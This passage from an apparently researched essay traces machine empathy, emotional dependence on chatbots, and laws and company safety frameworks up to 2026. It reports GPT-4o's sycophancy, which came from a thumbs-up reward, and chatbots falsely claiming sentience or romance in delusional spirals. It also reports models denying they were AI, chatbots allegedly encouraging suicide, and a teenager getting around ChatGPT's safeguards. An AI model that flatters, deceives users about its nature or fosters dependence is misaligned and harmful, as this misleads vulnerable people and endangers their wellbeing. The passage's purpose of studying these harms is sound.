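A more cautious version of the belief is that machines can persuade, but not as well as a skilled and motivated person. This was true of Project Debater and probably of Cicero. By 2026 it was false for typed conversations between strangers, which include a good deal of fundraising, campaigning and fraud. It remains untested against a doctor whom a patient has known for years, or a friend talking in person. Speech could also narrow AI's lead, since the human debaters typed only about 34 words a minute and people talk several times faster.

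None of the experiments tested the claim about feeling.

The cautious version of the belief matters most to the question of delay, because it was a fair reading of the evidence until about 2023. A research director who watched Natarajan win in 2019 had no reason to expect a machine to beat world champions seven years later. But machine persuasion was worth testing even if machines were worse at it than people. Researchers could have had a few hundred people talk with GPT-3 in 2020 and asked for their opinions before and after, using methods that psychologists had used for decades.

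## 2017 to 2026: Machine empathy and emotional dependence

People who chatted with an AI fundraiser rated it as more empathetic than professional canvassers, though many philosophers and clinicians would say "empathetic" was the wrong word. In *Empathy in the Age of AI*, Lantos recalls that thoughtful physicians assumed for years that AI would handle billing and data entry and leave doctors free to be more humane, because machines "could never be empathic". Anyone who divided the work that way also assumed that patients would not find a machine comforting.

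### Whether a machine can empathize

Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather argued in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (2021) that empathic AI is "impossible, immoral, or both". They divided empathy into cognitive empathy (recognising what someone feels), emotional empathy (sharing the feeling) and motivational empathy (wanting to help). They accepted that AI might become very good at cognitive empathy, but pointed out that psychopaths are very good at it too, and that this makes them better at manipulating people.

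Their argument has four steps:

1. A doctor who empathizes imagines what a particular moment, such as hearing a cancer diagnosis, feels like to this patient. The doctor's own emotional response guides that effort.
2. Patients benefit. They tell more of their medical history to a doctor who seems attuned to them, they are more likely to follow treatment (about half of medical recommendations go unfollowed), and they cope better with bad news.
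3. An AI system has no emotions to guide its attention and no intention to help. It can only apply general patterns to data about a patient, so if it does "care" for someone, it does so by accident.
4. Simulated empathy therefore deceives patients who take it for the real thing. Patients who know it is simulated should not get the same benefits, because those came from feeling that somebody was worried about them.

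The third step is weak because a drug has no intention to help either, yet nobody thinks that a well-tested drug works by accident. The fourth step includes a prediction about patients, which Montemayor and colleagues acknowledged needed testing. They also conceded that better outcomes require the patient to feel empathized with, but may not require the doctor to have any special inner experience. If a program could make a patient feel empathized with when the patient knew it was a program, much of the clinical argument would fail, even if the claim about feeling were true.

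Their ethical argument would hold even if the programs worked well. They feared that hospitals short of money would call such programs empathic, hire fewer people to comfort patients, and gradually teach the public to expect less. This is a version of the claim about roles.

The dispute is partly about definitions. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* points out that health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, which a machine could plausibly do. A definition that also requires the machine to feel something is stricter.

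Perry raised a different objection in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023), and *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* (Rubin, Arnon and colleagues, 2024) explains it in more detail. People ration empathy because it takes time and emotional effort, and they give more of it to those they are close to. When a friend listens for an hour, you learn that you matter to her. A chatbot gives up nothing to offer sympathy, and it would respond just as warmly to anyone else. In *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), Perry added that human empathy leads people to expect future closeness and commitment, and that it loses this function when it becomes effortless or automated. If she is right, the same words will help people less when they think a machine wrote them.

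*In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) sets aside whether AI can empathize and considers how its expressions of empathy make people feel. People care about television characters they know are fictional, and they often tell a program things they would hide from someone who might judge them. In the researchers' informal tests, ChatGPT kept expressing sympathy and did not favour one ethnic or religious group over another. The researchers thought people might live better lives if AI helped them feel heard and cared for.

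They also warned that people used to a chatbot's tireless sympathy might find their friends disappointing and lose practice at sympathising themselves. They added that a chatbot that validates everything could encourage someone to exploit a partner, and that one that has won a user's trust could serve its maker's interests instead of the user's.

Both sides of this debate therefore expected machines to influence people. Montemayor and colleagues called simulated empathy manipulative because it sets off social responses in the patient's brain that "should not be triggered", an objection that applies only if machines affect people emotionally. They worried more about manipulation because they were certain that AI feels nothing.

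### Comparing doctors' replies with ChatGPT's

For *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (2023), Ayers, Poliak and colleagues took 195 medical questions that were posted on Reddit in October 2022 and answered there by verified physicians. They gave the same questions to ChatGPT that December, a few weeks after its release. Health professionals then compared the two answers to each question without knowing who had written which, with three judging each pair.

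The evaluators preferred ChatGPT's answer to the physician's in 78.6% of the 585 evaluations. They rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians' answers. One question came from a person who had splashed bleach in an eye and was afraid of going blind. The physician began, "Sounds like you will be fine", and gave the number of a poison helpline. ChatGPT began with sympathy and explained how to rinse the eye.

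The physicians were unpaid volunteers whose answers averaged 52 words, while ChatGPT's averaged 211. The evaluators were members of the research team, not the people who had asked the questions. The result shows that ChatGPT could write a kinder message than a busy doctor typically posted online, but not how a patient would feel on receiving it.

Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, asked 1,454 members of the public to imagine being the patient, using 65 of the same questions. They varied both who had written the answer and who participants thought had written it. The average empathy ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, were:

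| | Told that a chatbot wrote it | Told that a physician wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot wrote it | 3.30 | 3.65 |
| A physician wrote it | 2.33 | 2.58 |

Changing the real author made a difference of about one point, compared with about a third of a point or less for changing the stated author. Assistants who examined the wording without knowing the purpose of the research found more reassurance and validation in the chatbot's answers, and thought the physicians sounded much more rushed. Some of AI's advantage in such studies may therefore come from having unlimited time.

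In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) made a tougher comparison, between GPT-4 and five trained volunteers from a Canadian crisis line. Both wrote replies to people describing good and bad experiences. Readers rated GPT-4's replies as more compassionate, by 0.83 points on a five-point scale when they did not know who had written them and by 0.38 when they did. However, the volunteers were used to comforting callers by telephone, and their written replies scored no better than those of ordinary people the researchers had picked for writing compassionately.

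People may like language models' empathic responses partly because they follow a formula. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues identified ten tactics, such as paraphrasing what someone has said and validating their feelings, and concluded that models consistently combine them in a way people like. Experiments with a single reply cannot detect whether a formula that comforts a reader once becomes irritating by the fiftieth conversation, as it may.

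### The effect of knowing that a machine wrote it

Only the recipient of a message can report whether it made them feel understood, though outsiders can judge whether it sounds kind. USC Marshall's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Can Help People Feel Heard* describes a 2024 experiment in which Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak sent people replies from an AI or an untrained person and varied what they told recipients about the source. AI's replies made people feel more heard than the untrained person's did, but believing that a reply came from AI reduced that feeling by about as much.

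*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of labelling a reply as human or AI. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, AI wrote every reply, but the researchers attributed some of them to people. Participants found the replies more supportive and felt better after reading them when they thought a person had written them. Even suspecting that the supposed person had used AI reduced the benefit. The label mattered most for replies that expressed shared feeling and care, as one would expect from Perry's argument.

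A label does not change the words, so these results show that how much a machine's sympathy helps people depends partly on whether they believe it can feel. The claim that machines cannot feel therefore has some practical importance. It does not show that a machine's sympathy cannot help people, because people who know they are reading a machine's words can still feel heard.

Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let participants choose whether to receive empathy from a person or from AI. In the most realistic of their four studies, 148 people each described six situations from their own lives and received real, truthfully labelled replies from the sources they had chosen. Across the four studies, participants chose a person 57% to 62% of the time, but rated AI's replies as more empathetic and said those replies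 made them feel more heard.

In the study about people's own lives, the difference was only about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. The difference was similarly small in a study that used carefully selected human replies, and much larger when undergraduate assistants wrote the replies. Participants rated only replies from sources they had chosen, so they may have picked AI for problems that suited it. The human writers were also strangers, and nobody knows how AI would have compared with a close friend.

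Wenger and colleagues found partial support for Perry's view that effort matters. Participants felt more heard when they thought more effort had gone into a reply, but they thought AI had made more effort than people had. They may have mistaken length and detail for effort, or answered as if the AI were a person.

The preference for people is a good reason to let patients choose a human, but it doesn't mean they always will. In the study of real situations, about a quarter of participants chose AI most of the time, even though a person was equally available and cost them nothing extra. At two in the morning, a patient may have no one to talk to except a chatbot.

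### Replika and the 2023 update

Companies had started selling machine companionship years before these experiments. Eugenia Kuyda's company, Luka, launched the companion chatbot Replika in 2017. She had earlier built a chatbot from the text messages of a friend who had died. Replika let users name a companion, talk to it every day and, if they wished, treat it as a romantic partner. Inzlicht and colleagues reported that Replika had 2 million users and that some felt deep affection for companions they called boyfriends or girlfriends.

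In February 2023, soon after Italy's data protection authority acted against Luka, the company stopped its chatbot Replika from taking part in erotic role-play. Users complained that their companions had become cold or had turned into strangers, and some said Luka had lobotomised the chatbots. Moderators of a Reddit forum for Replika users posted links to suicide-prevention services. Luka restored the old behaviour for existing users the following month.

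A team led by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School studied this episode in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI*, which first circulated as a working paper in 2024. They found that users who thought their companion had lost its identity were more likely to mourn it and to value the new version less. In further studies, users of companion chatbots reported feeling closer to the chatbot than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn its loss more than that of various other products.

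This is strong evidence against the claim about effect as it applies to attachment. It is weaker evidence of emotional dependence, since people grieve for pets without having been harmed by owning them. People who post on a forum about their companion are also likely to be among the most devoted users. But the episode showed that a company can change or withdraw someone's companion overnight, a risk that earlier writers on attachment to machines, such as Turkle, had said little about.

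### Heavy users of ChatGPT

In March 2025, OpenAI and MIT published two linked papers on emotional use of ChatGPT, a general assistant that OpenAI does not market as a companion. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, by Phang and colleagues, used automated tools to look for signs of emotion in more than 3 million conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. A small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations.

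The other paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, reports a randomised trial. Fang, Liu and colleagues had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

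People who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, socialised less and reported more dependence and problematic use, whichever version they had. The voice versions at first seemed better than text at limiting loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones but tended to produce less dependence, which does not fit the assumption that confiding in a machine is what makes people depend on it.

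The researchers randomised the type of voice and conversation, but participants chose how long to talk. The trial therefore cannot establish whether heavy use makes people lonely or lonely people use ChatGPT heavily. Loneliness and heavy use could also reinforce each other. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT left the average participant better or worse off.

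Research on a dedicated companion service found a similar pattern. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), researchers from Stanford and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, and analysed chats that some of them donated. People with fewer social ties were more likely to use the service for companionship. Those who used it mainly for that purpose reported lower well-being, especially if they used it intensively, disclosed a lot and had little support from other people. Because the survey was taken at a single point in time, it cannot show whether using the service for companionship lowered well-being or people with lower well-being sought it out. It suggests, though, that the people with most to gain from a companion are also the most likely to have a bad experience with one.

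### GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of it praising bad ideas and endorsing their anger and suspicions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies, and that it believed this had weakened the main reward that kept sycophancy in check. This resembles the amplification that Shapira and colleagues later worked out mathematically. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because the standard tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it.

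OpenAI's account is unusually useful for judging whether the belief in human uniqueness caused delay, because the company gave its reasons soon after the event. None of the tests a model had to pass before release measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance but had not yet made that research part of the release process. It also said that people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier. None of this suggests that OpenAI thought a machine could not win people's affection. Its August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o had warned about emotional reliance and described a tester telling the model that this was their last day together.

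Users' attachment to GPT-4o became obvious when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025. Many protested that they had lost a friend or a confidant, while others missed a tool that suited their work. OpenAI restored paying users' access to the old model within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that people seemed more attached to particular models than to earlier technologies. Users protested again in January 2026, when the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

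In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that came to about 1.2 million people. The company cautioned that because such conversations are rare and hard to detect, a different method could produce a considerably different estimate.

Sycophancy can also make a product more attractive while serving its users badly. In experiments published in 2026, Cheng and colleagues had people discuss personal conflicts with either a sycophantic AI or one that disagreed more readily. People who used the sycophantic AI were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. Being willing to use an AI again is much weaker than craving it, but the findings show why a company cannot rely on customer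 satisfaction to detect problems.

### Deaths, delusions and lawsuits

In 2023 a Belgian widow said that her husband had killed himself after weeks of conversations about climate change with Eliza, a chatbot on the app Chai. Inzlicht and colleagues cited the case when they warned about sympathy without moral judgement.

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI's developer and Google in a Florida federal court over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that the service had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship with a chatbot and that this had led to his suicide. In May 2025 the judge allowed most of her claims to proceed. The companies agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused his death.

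Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT had become his closest confidant, discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had got around its safety measures. Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025, four over suicides and three over delusions or other psychological harm.

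The complaints quote conversations at length, which makes them more informative than most anecdotes, but the plaintiffs' lawyers selected the passages. Suicide usually has several causes, and among hundreds of millions of users, some would have died by suicide even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. Individual cases therefore cannot show whether chatbots have raised or lowered the number of suicides.

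*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore et al., 2026) examined complete chat records, totaling 391,562 messages, from 19 people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. About 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking, and chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages. Claims of sentience and declarations of romantic interest were much more common in longer conversations.

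Some users in these chats came to believe that the claim about feeling was false, and the chatbot encouraged them. Defenders of the claim seldom discuss this. The researchers chose people who had already reported harm, so the percentages don't measure how often ordinary users become deluded. It is also unclear from the records whether long conversations produce these exchanges or whether people who are having them keep talking for longer.

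### Evidence of benefit and doubts about addiction

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that talking to a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching online videos. The improvement recurred over a week of daily use. Feeling heard explained much of the improvement, so the quality that makes people attached to a chatbot also seems to help them.

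*Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples et al., 2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 30 of them (3%) said that it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. Their claims call for the same caution as those in the lawsuits. They may be right, but the survey had no comparison group and could not include anyone who had died or stopped using the app.

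Better evidence comes from a trial of the kind John McCarthy called for in 1976. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) tested Therabot, a program trained for therapy, on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders. After four weeks, users' symptoms had fallen more than those of people on a waiting list. Users rated their bond with the program about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with a human therapist.

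This at least partly contradicts the prediction by Montemayor and colleagues that patients who knew they were using a machine would miss out on the benefits of feeling cared for, though other features of the program may explain the improvement. The study compared Therabot with no treatment, so it does not show that Therabot is as good as a therapist. Staff also monitored the conversations for signs of danger, which nobody does when someone uses a general chatbot as a therapist at home.

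In the largest survey of young people, Gallup questioned more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, according to 404 Media's "Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions" (November 2026). It found that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but about 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship.

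Even if everyone without such a friendship had used an AI companion, they would make up only about a fifth of the young people who had used one. Most of the others had apparently added a chatbot to their friends instead of replacing them. That is reassuring, given Turkle's fear that people would come to prefer machines. But people can put less and less into a friendship without ending it, and a single survey would miss that change.

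Researchers also disagree about whether words such as "attachment" and "addiction" fit people's use of chatbots. PsyPost reported on 2 December 2026 that a review of 12 studies in the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports* had found no proof that users form true attachments to chatbots or become addicted to them. Psychologists use both terms more strictly than most people do. Attachment means relying on someone as a source of safety, seeking them out when distressed and suffering when separated from them. Addiction involves losing control over a habit and continuing despite serious harm. Someone who agrees on a questionnaire that she would miss her chatbot does not necessarily meet either definition.

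The grief of Replika's users and the protests over GPT-4o look like distress at separation, but both come from people who chose to speak up. To find out how common dependence is, researchers would need to recruit people before they start using an AI companion, follow them for a year or more, and ask some of them to stop for a while. Without such a study, the lack of proof of addiction is weak evidence that it is rare, though it is a good reason not to treat every devoted user as an addict.

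## 2010 to 2026: Laws and company safety frameworks

Lawmakers and companies usually have to give reasons for their rules, so laws and company policies are a good record of what they believed about machines that persuade or comfort people. Some of the earliest rule-makers assumed that machines could influence people, years before any program could hold a decent conversation.

### Robot toys, Twitter bots and a European checklist

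In September 2010, two British research councils invited specialists in robotics, law, the arts and social science to a retreat on the place of robots in society. The group wrote five principles for people who design, sell and use robots. *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) reprinted them with the original commentary. The fourth was that nobody should use "the illusion of emotions and intent" to exploit vulnerable users.

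The group thought that robot toys could give pleasure, comfort and even some companionship to people who could not keep a pet. But once a family had grown attached to a toy, its manufacturer might claim that the toy had needs or desires and charge the family for meeting them. To protect buyers, the group wanted anyone who owned or met a robot to be able to "lift the curtain", as in *The Wizard of Oz*, and find out what it really was. It suggested using bar codes or a public register for this, and admitted that this principle was the hardest of the five to express clearly.

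The group therefore accepted that robots feel nothing but rejected the claim that they could not affect people emotionally. It expected people to become attached to robots and companies to notice this attachment. The harm it described was mainly financial, and it did not discuss whether an owner might come to need the toy.

In *Vulnerable users* (2017), Emily Collins questioned whether the fourth principle was right about the relationship between robots and people. Other critics complained that the fourth principle never defined deceptive behaviour, which is a serious gap when a toy's large eyes may be enough to win a child's affection. The five principles were not binding, but Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark cited them in a 2015 list of research priorities for beneficial AI, and a British standard on robot ethics incorporated them in 2016. Some AI safety researchers therefore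 had a written warning about emotional exploitation before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared, although they may not have given the fourth principle much thought.

California's legislators were worried about elections when they passed *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), which made it illegal to mislead people online about a bot's artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Anyone who discloses the bot is not liable. The law took effect on 1 July 2019, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2018) called it the first of its kind in the United States.

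The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an early version of the bill, *SB 1001 (Hertzberg)* (2018), gives the reasons. Senator Robert Hertzberg, the bill's author, argued that people used bots to spread misleading news and "reshape political debates". The committee cited an estimate that as many as 15% of Twitter accounts, or about 48 million, were automated, and described a company that had supplied more than 200 million followers to over 200,000 customers. Oxford University researchers had found that automated accounts supporting Donald Trump overwhelmed those supporting Hillary Clinton by five to one shortly before the 2016 election. These programs had only "rudimentary communication skills", and their designers meant them to rant, confuse people about facts or muddy discussions.

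The committee clearly believed that machines could influence voters through sheer numbers. A thousand crude accounts can make a fringe opinion look popular even if none of them could persuade anyone in a conversation, so legislators could support this law without expecting chatbots to be persuasive.

Legislators also narrowed the bill before passing it. The March 2018 version covered any conversation in which someone used an undisclosed bot with the intention of misleading people. It also required platforms with at least 50 million monthly American users to investigate reports of suspected bots, normally within 72 hours. Opponents objected that the definition of a bot was too broad, and the committee agreed that "intention of misleading" needed clarifying. The final law covers only bots used to influence sales or votes, and it puts no duty on platforms. It therefore doesn't apply to a chatbot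 that poses as a person and befriends someone, unless the chatbot is also used to influence a sale or a vote.

A European Union expert group came closer to today's concerns in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published on 8 April 2019. The guidelines included a checklist for developers. One question was whether they had assessed if their system "encourages humans to develop attachment and empathy towards the system". Another was whether the system clearly signalled that its social interaction was simulated and that it could not understand or feel. The final checklist, published in 2020, added questions about addictive behaviour, manipulation, and what developers had done in case users became disproportionately attached.

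The checklist described emotional dependence early and in specific terms, but it was voluntary, and developers faced no penalty for bad answers.

### How well disclosure protects people

The British group, the California legislature and the European experts all assumed that people are safer once they know they are dealing with a machine. That is sensible when the influence depends on a mistake about who is speaking. A man who sends money to a woman he met online would probably stop if he learned that she was a program. A voter may take a hundred angry posts less seriously after learning that one person's software wrote them all.

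Criminals have no reason to comply, however. In the week-long trust experiment published in 2025, the AI models denied being AI, as a fraudster would want them to. Labels added by somebody else also have limited effect. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which warnings on AI-generated videos raised viewers' accuracy at identifying them from 10.7% to only 21.6%.

Telling people that they are dealing with an AI does little to reduce its persuasiveness. Believers in conspiracy theories changed their minds in conversations with an AI, even though they knew it was one. Bengio and colleagues concluded that labelling content as AI-generated has not proven effective at reducing manipulation. They also reported that people who know a lot about AI, or use it often, are just as likely to be deceived as other people.

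Disclosure does even less for users of companion apps, who already know they are talking to an AI. Weizenbaum's secretary knew that ELIZA was a machine, and so did the people who mourned their Replika companions. In experiments, though, people felt less comforted by a reply when they thought a machine had written it. A reminder might therefore weaken an attachment slightly, but it would probably also reduce any benefit from the conversation.

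Disclosure is still worth requiring, because most people who are offered a choice prefer sympathy from a human, and they cannot act on that preference unless they know whether they are talking to one. It also costs little. But relying on disclosure as the main protection meant accepting a weaker version of the claim about effect, in which a machine can influence people only while they mistake it for a person.

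### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed a general law on AI in April 2021. The proposal's ban on manipulation became much broader before the EU adopted the law in 2024.

| | Proposal of 2021 | Law of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques | Subliminal ones, beyond a person's consciousness | Also "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" |
| Intention | Used in order to distort behaviour | Having that objective or that effect |
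| Harm | Physical or psychological | Any significant harm, including financial |
| Vulnerable people | Those vulnerable because of age or disability | Also those vulnerable because of their social or economic situation |

The first version would have missed nearly everything researchers have since measured, because a chatbot makes its arguments openly. When the Commission published the proposal, it justified the narrow wording by saying that existing laws on data protection, consumer protection and digital services could deal with other manipulation of adults, because those laws guaranteed that people were properly informed and free to choose. The Commission was again relying on information to protect people, and did not argue that machines were incapable of manipulating anyone.

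ChatGPT accounts for only part of the change. On 6 December 2022, national governments approved a text that covered effects as well as objectives. ChatGPT had been available for six days, too short a time to have shaped a document that diplomats had negotiated for over a year. The European Parliament added manipulative and deceptive techniques in June 2023, when chatbots were front-page news.

The EU AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation has applied since 2 February 2025. Companies that violate it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's guidance extends the ban to systems that picked up manipulative techniques in training, even if no one intended it. That could cover a model that learned from people's ratings to flatter them.

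Enforcing the ban will be difficult. A regulator has to show that the system appreciably impaired people's ability to make an informed decision, that they made a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that significant harm resulted or was reasonably likely. Experiments establish only an average effect, so a regulator cannot use them to determine whether a particular pensioner would have made the same investment anyway.

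The law also requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are talking to AI, unless this is obvious. Under the original timetable, this duty applies from 2 August 2026. The law does not list companion chatbots as a high-risk use, so for many of them the main relevant rules are this duty and the ban on manipulation.

### Rules for companion chatbots

In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority became the first regulator to act against a companion chatbot when it ordered Luka, Replika's developer, to stop processing Italian users' personal data. The authority argued that Replika could increase the risks to children and emotionally fragile people by affecting their moods, and it objected that nothing prevented children from using the chatbot. In April 2025 it fined Luka €5 million and opened a separate inquiry into how the company had trained its model.

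The authority fined Luka for lacking a proper legal basis for using people's data, for an inadequate privacy notice and for failing to check ages. Although it clearly believed that a chatbot could affect people emotionally, it did not have to establish that Replika had made anyone dependent. Its decision gives little guidance to a company that handles data lawfully but sells a product users cannot give up.

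New York and California passed laws that address users' relationships with AI companions. New York's took effect on 5 November 2025 and California's on 1 January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to crisis services. New York also requires companies to tell users that the companion is not human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. California requires companies to give a similar reminder every three hours to users they know to be children, and to suggest a break. California's law also allows people harmed by a violation to sue.

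California's 2018 law was about automated accounts. Its newer law covers systems "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and able to sustain a relationship over many conversations. By adopting this definition, legislators abandoned, at least for attachment, the claim that machines cannot affect people as other humans do.

The periodic reminders have the same weakness as the older disclosure rules, since someone in the third hour of a conversation with a companion is unlikely to have forgotten that it is an AI. The crisis procedures are more promising because they would help even users who know this. Nobody has yet established how well either measure works.

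On the day he signed California's law, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom accepted that the danger was real and supported the bill's aim, but he feared that it could amount to a total ban on children using such products.

In August 2025, Illinois prohibited the use of AI to provide therapy, although licensed therapists may still use it for administrative work. The ban puts into law a version of the claim that some roles should be reserved for humans. Illinois officials argued that patients deserved qualified professionals and needed protection from harmful advice, whereas Weizenbaum had feared that machine therapy would change how people saw themselves.

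China's internet regulator published draft rules in December 2025 for AI services that imitate human personalities and engage users emotionally. Under the draft, companies could not design these services with the goal of replacing human contact or causing addiction. They would have to watch for signs of dependence, intervene when they found it, and remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. The government issued the final rules in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. The Chinese rules go further than the American laws by requiring companies to look for dependence itself. They also require companies to monitor users' emotions, which raises the same privacy concerns that led Italy to act.

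In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots. The commission said it acted because chatbots imitate human emotions and communicate like a friend, which may lead people, especially children and teenagers, to trust them and form relationships with them. It used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

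Deaths seem to have prompted much of this activity. Megan Garcia, who had sued over her son's suicide, campaigned for California's law. Legislators cited such cases more readily than laboratory results, although experiments showing that people could feel cared for by a machine had been available for two decades.

### OpenAI adds persuasion and removes it

AI companies also write policies on which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) listed persuasion as one of four kinds of catastrophic risk, alongside cyberattacks, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion, such as a one-to-one conversation or a highly polished podcast, is rare because it takes so much human effort. It argued that a model could produce content as persuasive as its abilities allow at almost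 no cost.

| Risk level | What the model's persuasion is comparable to | What OpenAI expected to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Negligible impact, because such articles are already common |
| Medium | An op-ed in a reputable newspaper, or a conversation with a typical person | Significant help for biased journalism, election campaigns, scams and spear phishing |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Possibly dramatic effects on elections |
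| Critical | Something that could get almost anyone to act against their natural interest | A weapon for controlling countries and extracting secrets |

OpenAI committed to releasing only models that scored medium or below with safeguards in place. Its persuasion category included tests of deception and social engineering, so it covered fraud as well as politics. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had recently written that he expected AI to achieve "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", according to The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks*. Bostrom had expected the two to arrive at about the same time.

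In 2023 OpenAI, the best-known AI company, rejected the claim about effect and made a commitment that could have forced it to give up a product. But the commitment was vague where it mattered most, because OpenAI did not explain how to recognise a country-wide change agent and called its estimates of the thresholds speculative.

OpenAI later rated its o1 model a medium risk for persuasion. The model's arguments were about as persuasive as human-written text on the same topics, but did not outperform top human writers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as "medium risk" for persuasion and bioweapons*, the model's persuasiveness was part of the reason for its overall medium rating.

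OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, removed persuasion from the tracked risks. The company gave two reasons. It believed that many of the challenges "require solutions at a systemic or societal level", and that persuasion did "not fit the criteria for inclusion". It now tracked a risk only if the risk met five conditions:

1. There is a plausible way for the ability to cause severe harm.
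2. Tests can measure the ability.
3. The harm would be severe, meaning that thousands of people would die or be gravely injured, or that the economic damage would reach hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. The outcome is new, in the sense that nobody could achieve it at that scale or cost with the tools available in about 2021.
5. The harm is immediate, or becomes inevitable because nothing feasible could put it right.

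OpenAI did not specify which conditions persuasion did not meet. Severity alone can't explain the change, because the 2023 policy used almost the same threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or the death or severe harm of many people. The fifth condition is a better explanation, because a campaign that shifts opinion over months, or an AI companion that gradually replaces someone's friends, does harm slowly and leaves time to respond. The fourth condition could also exclude propaganda, since governments used it effectively long before 2021.

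These conditions suit the harms of weapons better than the harms of relationships with chatbots. A company that uses them will tend to leave out emotional dependence, however strong the evidence becomes, because the harm is spread across many people and builds up over time. Leaving it out is a choice about which harms deserve the strictest controls, and a person could make that choice while believing that chatbots are extremely persuasive.

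A less flattering explanation is that the persuasion category had become inconvenient. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) noted that recent models had already reached medium, one level below the level that barred release under the old policy. However, Fortune (2025) reported that the same update allowed OpenAI to release high-risk models if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. Even if OpenAI had kept the category, a high persuasion score would no longer have blocked a release, although OpenAI would have had to show that its safeguards worked. Published sources don't establish how much inconvenience influenced the decision.

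OpenAI still planned to restrict political campaigning and lobbying through its terms of service, watch for misuse, and keep studying its models' "persuasive and relational capabilities", including their effects on emotional well-being. It also supported laws on tracing the origin of AI-generated content, another form of disclosure. Its policy kept some social engineering in a category for further research, as one of the skills a model might need to carry out a long attack by itself.

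The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI no longer included persuasion even as a research category. He had thought its inclusion was one of the best features of the original policy, and noted that similar policies at other companies lacked it.

### Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the European code

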